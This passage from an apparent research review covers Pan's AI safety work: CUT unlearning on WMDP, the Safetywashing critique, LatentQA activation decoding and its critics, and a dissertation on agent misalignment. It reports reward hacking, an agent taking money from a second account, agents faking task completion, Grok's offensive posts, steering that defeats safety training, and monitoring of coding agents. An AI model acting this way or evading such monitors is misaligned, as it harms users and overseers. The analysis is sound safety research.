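M_old and M_new are the activations of the original model and the copy, and E is an average over texts. The first loss is small when the copy's activations on a hazardous text x_f match the original's after a push of size c towards the novice. The second is small when the two models' activations match on an ordinary text x_r. A larger α protects general knowledge better but makes hazardous knowledge harder to remove.

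The team tested CUT on two open models. Random guessing scores 25% on both WMDP and MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. MT-Bench measures how well a model holds a conversation.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
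| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

Three existing unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that did best on biology left the score at 45.2% and reduced MMLU to 53.7%. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

CUT lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly and preserved performance in college biology and computer science fairly well, but scores on virology and computer security fell sharply. Doctors and security staff need that knowledge, and the method could not separate it cleanly from what an attacker needs. Li and colleagues suggest giving most users the unlearned model and approved professionals the original.

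It is also unclear whether unlearning removes the knowledge or only hides it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the right answers in the unlearned models' activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge. An automated attack also failed to extract answers, but the team tried it on just one question from each of the two fields. Other researchers have since recovered knowledge from models after unlearning.

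A low WMDP score after unlearning therefore shows that the model no longer answers such questions in the normal way, which is useful for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and controls how people use it. Unlearning offers much less protection once anyone can download the model and train it further, a problem that Li and colleagues leave to later work.

### Safety benchmarks and general ability

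Pan also advised on *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which questioned many of the field's benchmarks. The paper examined whether safety scores measure safety or just how capable a model is. If a bigger model automatically gets a better safety score, a company can present ordinary progress as safety progress, which the authors call safetywashing.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They gave each model a single capability score, using the combination of tests along which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both, and −100% that the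 order was reversed.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI, disutility | −49.9% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | −46.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI, violations | −53.0% |
| WMDP, biology | −87.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% |

About half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely linked to general ability and so failed their test, including ETHICS, an early benchmark by Hendrycks. They suggest that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, which more capable models have more of, whereas MACHIAVELLI measures how models tend to behave.

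They describe MACHIAVELLI's correlation of −49.9% as low, which is generous, since it falls below their 40% threshold only because it is negative. More capable models tended to behave somewhat worse in the games, although the differences were small. This fits the worry behind the benchmark, but it also means that a weak model can look well behaved because it plays badly, as Llama 2 may have done in the repeat experiment.

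WMDP scores are as strongly correlated with general ability as ETHICS scores are, but negatively. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since a company cannot improve its score by building a more capable model. That is right, but a company could improve its score by building a less capable one. WMDP scores are most informative when researchers compare the same model before and after unlearning, as Li and colleagues did. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often ignore rules for using a benchmark once it becomes popular.

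Several people who built these benchmarks also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, so it is not an outside review. A low correlation with capability rules out only one way a benchmark could be misleading, and the authors acknowledge that it doesn't show the benchmark measures safety well.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

MACHIAVELLI was still in use in late 2025, when the Center launched a public dashboard comparing the leading models. It is one of six tests averaged in the dashboard's Risk Index, which runs from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. According to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score at the time, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth. MACHIAVELLI and one other test are based on text adventure games, so the usefulness of a third of the index depends on how well behavior in such games predicts behavior elsewhere.

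WMDP is not one of the six tests. For biology, the index measures how useful a model is in answering virology questions that could serve good or bad purposes. A model can do well on this test by refusing to share knowledge it has, whereas WMDP measures only the knowledge. Other groups still use WMDP to follow changes over time. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of a project that tracks the risks of leading models, reports that scores on the chemistry questions rose slightly over a year. The project's broader index of biological risk rose by 38%.

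The dashboard also tracks progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), using the definition in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which has Hendrycks as first author and Pan as one of 30 co-authors. The paper defines AGI as an AI system that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It divides that thinking into separate abilities, following a standard psychological theory of human intelligence.

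The collaboration seems to have continued into 2026. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a paper from that May, lists Hendrycks, Devin Kim and an "Alex Pan" among its authors. This is probably the same Pan, since *Safetywashing* also lists Pan as Alex, and Pan thanks a Devin on xAI's safety team in the dissertation. The paper is about models that seem neutral in any single answer but treat political sides differently across many answers.

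## LatentQA, the dissertation and safety work at xAI

MACHIAVELLI and WMDP test what a model does and which questions it can answer. Pan's last Berkeley project instead examines a model's activations, which can show what the model is likely to do before it has written anything. Older tools usually return a number or a single word. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property in the activations, so it finds only what they thought to look for. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations in plain sentences. They had released a first version in December 2024 (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), so other groups had already tested and extended the method by the time the paper appeared at ICLR.

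### How LatentQA works

The model under study is called the target. The model that answers questions about it is called the decoder, and it starts as a copy of the target. To train the decoder, the researchers needed activations whose meaning they already knew, so they told the target how to behave and recorded what happened inside it. A typical training example takes four steps:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview writes an instruction (be a pirate), an ordinary question (what color is the sky?) and a reply that follows the instruction ("It be blue, matey").
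2. It then writes a question and answer about that behavior, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
3. The target processes the text, and the researchers record its activations.
4. The decoder receives the activations and the question, and learns to produce the answer.

The full dataset has 16,732 examples. The instruction sets a goal in 4,670 of them, sets a persona in 3,359, and gives the target information to use in 8,703.

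Early decoders often failed on new material, partly because they could copy the word "pirate" from the activations of the instruction. In some examples, the researchers therefore kept only the activations from the question about the sky. These still contain information about the instruction, because a language model uses earlier words when it processes later ones. The researchers also varied which parts of the conversation the activations came from. They had o1-preview write the replies because the target model did not always follow its instructions.

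The activations, h, come from layer 15 of the target, near the middle of the network. The researchers insert them into the decoder at layer 0, as if they were part of its prompt, which leaves the decoder as many layers as possible to process them. If q is the question and a₁, …, a_T are the words of the correct answer (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words), training minimizes this loss:

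L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | h, q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the decoder's adjustable parameters, and p_θ is the probability the decoder assigns to the next word. Suppose it assigns the three words of "Like a pirate" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If training raises the probability of "pirate" to 1, the loss falls to about 0.9.

The trained decoder can also steer the target. A researcher chooses a question and the answer they would like to be true, such as "Is the model biased?" and "No". They then calculate how to change the activations so that the decoder becomes more likely to give that answer:

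g = ∇_h log p_θ(a | h, q)

The gradient g is the direction in which the answer's probability rises fastest. In practice, the researchers carry the calculation back to the target's parameters and adjust those, so the target keeps its new behavior.

### Reading, steering and scale

In the first reading test, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, processed a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy", and the decoder had to answer a question such as what the country's currency is. The decoder had not seen any of these questions in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Patchscopes is an earlier method that inserts activations into a model without training the model to read them.

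| Fact | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Food's country of origin | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Product's company | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

The decoder beat Patchscopes on every kind of fact, by 38.2 points on average. It also beat the linear probes by 32.2 points on average, even though they were trained specifically on this task. The probes did better on athletes' positions.

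The second test was to uncover a hidden instruction. The researchers told the target to pretend to be a famous person and gave it ordinary requests. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, and GPT-4 used the decoder's answers to pick the most likely person. This identified all 25 personas in a varied set and 92% of a harder set of 25 scientists. When GPT-4 worked from the written conversation instead, it did 2.7 points worse on the varied set and 18.7 points worse on the scientists. In one case the conversation hinted at a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and the decoder's answer pointed to Shannon.

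The decoder had an advantage over GPT-4 because the target had been given the hidden instruction and GPT-4 had not. The test still shows that activations contain information missing from the visible conversation, though a company auditing its own model can usually read the instruction directly.

The researchers used steering to try to make Llama less biased. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether they describe people in trailer parks or in mansions as alcoholics. A model with no bias on this test would assign both sentences the same likelihood, so the average gap in likelihood would be 0 and the model would favour the stereotype in 50% of pairs.

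| Method | Average gap in log-likelihood | Stereotype more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.05 | 64.3% |
| Prompt asking for no bias | 3.95 | 67.9% |
| Representation engineering | 4.38 | 61.5% |
| Training on unbiased sentences | 4.61 | 64.5% |
| Training to prefer unbiased sentences (DPO) | 3.82 | 61.7% |
| LatentQA | 3.70 | 60.9% |

LatentQA was the only method with a statistically significant improvement on both measures. The improvement was small, though, and too close to DPO's to separate the two clearly given the margins of error (0.09 and 1.2 points). A more practical advantage is that LatentQA needed no examples of biased text, whereas DPO used 2,000 labelled sequences much like the test.

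Pan and colleagues also steered Llama to express love for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended the bridge's toll plaza. In an informal comparison, its replies were more fluent than those produced with representation engineering, which sometimes turned into gibberish. Steering the model towards malicious personas made it give harmful answers that its safety training normally prevents, so the technique could help attackers as well as auditors.

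Accuracy on the hidden-instruction test rose with model size. On the varied personas it was 30% with a 1-billion-parameter model, 96% with 3 billion and 100% with 8 billion. On the scientists it was 12%, 88% and 92%. The decoder's loss on new examples also fell with more training data. Pan and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at decoding their own activations. But the target and decoder grew together, so some of the gain may have come from larger targets playing their roles better, or from larger decoders knowing more about scientists.

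### Does the decoder read or guess?

The researchers accept that the decoder's answers may be made up, since nobody knows the true meaning of most activations. They argue that a decoder with made-up answers could not score so well on the reading tests or steer the target towards a chosen answer. This is a reasonable argument that the decoder gets something from the activations, but an auditor can't use it to check whether any particular answer is right.

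The reading tests are also easier to pass than they look. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues repeated the test of facts with a control that Pan's team had not used. They gave Llama 3.1 the original phrase and the question as text, with no activations. It averaged 64%, the same as a LatentQA decoder that read the activations. With Ministral, another small model, text alone scored 68% and the decoder 61%.

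Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the original phrase from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text also gave about 64%. A decoder could therefore pass the test by detecting that the phrase mentions Italy and using its own knowledge that Italy uses the euro. Pan's test can't rule this out, because the decoder is a copy of the target and starts with the same knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the target and the decoder different knowledge, the answers often reflected the decoder's.

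This is a serious problem for the test of facts. The hidden-instruction test is more convincing because a model given only the conversation did worse, but the decoder may still have only recovered words from the target's input. Stronger evidence would be a correct answer that is absent from that input and that the decoder could have obtained only from the target.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence. They trained decoders on about a million examples, combining Pan's data with yes-or-no questions and exercises in guessing the surrounding text. They then tested the decoders on models that had learned to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. A decoder trained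 only on Pan's data roughly matched the best earlier internal methods on all three secret-keeping tests, although the team had changed how they inserted the activations.

They also taught models facts about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and then gave the models only a name. The decoder had never seen these facts. It answered correctly about 14% of the time for the open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. So these decoders read some knowledge from the target, but they also guess. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the decoder often answers even when it has little information, because nobody trained it to express doubt.

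One remedy is to make the answers easier to check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a Transluce paper co-authored by Steinhardt, adds an encoder between the activations and the decoder. The encoder reduces the activations for each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those. Each concept has a short description, so a person can check whether the active concepts support the decoder's answer.

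For example, Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder what else the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases. Date-related concepts were active more than 90% of the time. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which is good independent evidence that the decoder was right.

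Another of their examples is less convincing. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. A supporting concept was active in 48 of 50 cases, but its description covers full stops and references to future events as well as legal matters, so it would probably be active in many unrelated texts.

The extra step can also lose information. Huang and colleagues tested the decoders on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. On one kind, removing the limit on concepts more than tripled the decoder's success rate. On another, the version with 16 concepts recognised the harmful request 50% of the time, while LatentQA and direct questions to the model stayed below 30%. Their LatentQA decoder was trained on different data from Pan's, so the results compare the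 two designs and don't test Pan's own decoder. How well LatentQA works on unfamiliar material remains an open problem, according to the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*

Pan's dissertation has three parts, each based on one paper. The first uses the 2024 paper on in-context reward hacking to model how misalignment arises, the second uses MACHIAVELLI to measure it, and the third uses LatentQA to characterize it inside models. Pan presents them as a road map for tools to "model, measure, monitor, and of course, mitigate misalignment".

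*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, WMDP and *Representation Engineering* appear in the dissertation only as citations, and the bibliography omits the power-grid paper. This fits the dissertation's subject. The dissertation describes AI agents as systems built on language models, which excludes the agents in the grid and traffic simulations, and WMDP is mainly about misuse rather than misalignment.

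The three parts are less connected than the road map suggests. In the LatentQA chapter, the decoder reads personas and facts, but never a misbehaving agent's goals. Pan mentions detecting misaligned goals as a possible future use. Applying LatentQA to the agents in the first part would have been difficult anyway, because they ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, whose activations outside researchers cannot access.

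Pan also writes that the work is already having real-world effects, and gives two kinds of evidence. One is that Anthropic has used LatentQA systems to investigate surprising model behavior. Pan's source is the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model. *Activation Oracles* provides some separate support, because several of its authors work at Anthropic and they trained and tested a decoder on Claude Haiku 3.5. This shows that Anthropic researchers have developed the method, but not that the company relies on it when deciding whether to release a model.

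The other claim is that the feedback loops in the 2024 paper "predated" loops that led to misalignment in xAI's Grok and OpenAI's Codex. The dates are right, but the evidence that feedback loops caused these failures is thin, especially for Grok. Pan cites NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which reports offensive posts that followed an update in July 2025. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had just told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and that Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed. Musk instead said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*.

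Both explanations could be partly right, but neither involves the kind of feedback loop that causes in-context reward hacking. Grok posts on X and learns partly from posts there, so a loop is possible, but new instructions would be enough to explain a sudden change.

The Codex example is a better match. Pan cites a March 2026 OpenAI post about monitoring the company's own coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that another model reviews each agent's actions and reasoning after a session and sends suspicious cases to people. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter who appears to work on the system describes the main problem as an obsession with "completing the task" or seeming to do so. This resembles the banking agent that met an error and took money from a second account. But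 an agent can also learn such persistence during training, and the comment doesn't show that feedback during the task caused it.

### At xAI

The Grok example comes from xAI, where Pan was working while finishing the PhD. In the acknowledgements, Pan thanks xAI's safety team for making "all the long nights a bit more bearable", but does not describe any projects there. The acknowledgements are therefore no basis for crediting Pan with Grok's safeguards or blaming Pan for its failures.
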